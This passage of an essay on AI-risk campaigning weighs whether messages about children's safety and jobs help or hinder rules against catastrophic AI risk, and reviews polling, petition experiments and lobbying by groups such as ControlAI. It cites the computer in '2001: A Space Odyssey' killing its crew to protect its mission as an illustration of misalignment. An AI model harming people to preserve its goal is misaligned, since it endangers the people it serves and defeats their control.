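Trippenbach and colleagues reply that rules prompted by everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic risks. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's death, legislators might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, protect whistleblowers and pay for harm. The officials who enforce these rules could later apply them to more dangerous systems. The founder who wrote about Social Change Lab's trial cites a British precedent. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen harmful material on social media, helped lead to the Online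 Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of content she saw. The founder also thinks a parent worried about AI companions may go on to ask why companies can't make them reliably safe.

The reply is more convincing for children than for jobs, because a law that makes chatbots safer for children has to deal with how companies test and release models, while a law can protect workers without doing so. The policies that gained support from Battiston and colleagues' statements included education and redistribution, neither of which would make a model safer. The theme that came first in the American ranking may therefore be one of the less useful for reducing AGI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at minor measures such as age limits on chatbots, and say that campaigners would have to make the connection to wider rules deliberately.

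A false message can also win support. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found in March 2026 that 57% of the 6,594 people it surveyed thought AI was moving too fast (Blue Rose Research, 2026). ITIF, a technology think tank, accused the firm in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of testing how well a false claim about job losses moved voters towards Democratic candidates. Whether or not that accusation is fair, an experiment that measures only persuasion would score a false claim highly if people believed it.

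Campaigners who fear extinction but talk to voters only about jobs would also be hiding their main reason for campaigning. AI companies do something uncomfortably similar when they tell customers about convenience and investors about existential risk. Engagious recommends a more open approach that starts with present harms, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, explains catastrophic risks and ends with specific rules. Its participants supported those rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign could mention catastrophe without needing voters to worry about it.

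Even this approach may not teach people much about how the harm could happen. The Hugging Face story reminded participants of films including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer kills the crew to protect its mission, and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which lorries come to life and attack people. Only the first is a fair picture of misalignment. In Wilson's pilot, the text that explained misalignment most directly scored lowest, though that may have been chance.

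Informing people can also persuade them. In an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, factual information significantly changed their views on using AI in government, while working under an "AI boss" hardly did (King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026)). Researchers could test whether the same is true of AGI risk by asking people, a week after they read a message, to explain how an AI system might do great harm without malice.

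### From an answer to an action

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% of the sample did. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any statement led more people to sign.

In Social Change Lab's trial, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure and the one from Battiston and colleagues' trial come from different countries and years, and signing may also have been easier in one trial than in the other. Battiston and colleagues had to put their link at the end of the survey, after several more questions, because the polling company wouldn't allow it earlier.

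Signing a petition is still one of the easiest political acts, and none of these tests measured whether people later donated money, contacted a legislator or voted differently. Real-world evidence is hard to interpret. According to the founder's essay, about 300 people joined a protest against AI extinction risk in London in February 2026, the largest ever by the campaign group PauseAI, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But joining a march takes much longer than signing a petition, and the people in Pennsylvania were trying to influence a single local decision.

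Warnings about extinction may also work better on legislators than on voters. According to the same essay, ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used these warnings to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators who agree to a meeting have time to hear the whole argument and can act on it, so the advice to start with jobs may not apply to them.

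A campaign could get much better evidence by randomly assigning districts to receive a leaflet about jobs, a leaflet about loss of control, or no leaflet, then asking legislators' offices how many letters about AI they received. Public records would show whether more people voted, but not whom they voted for.
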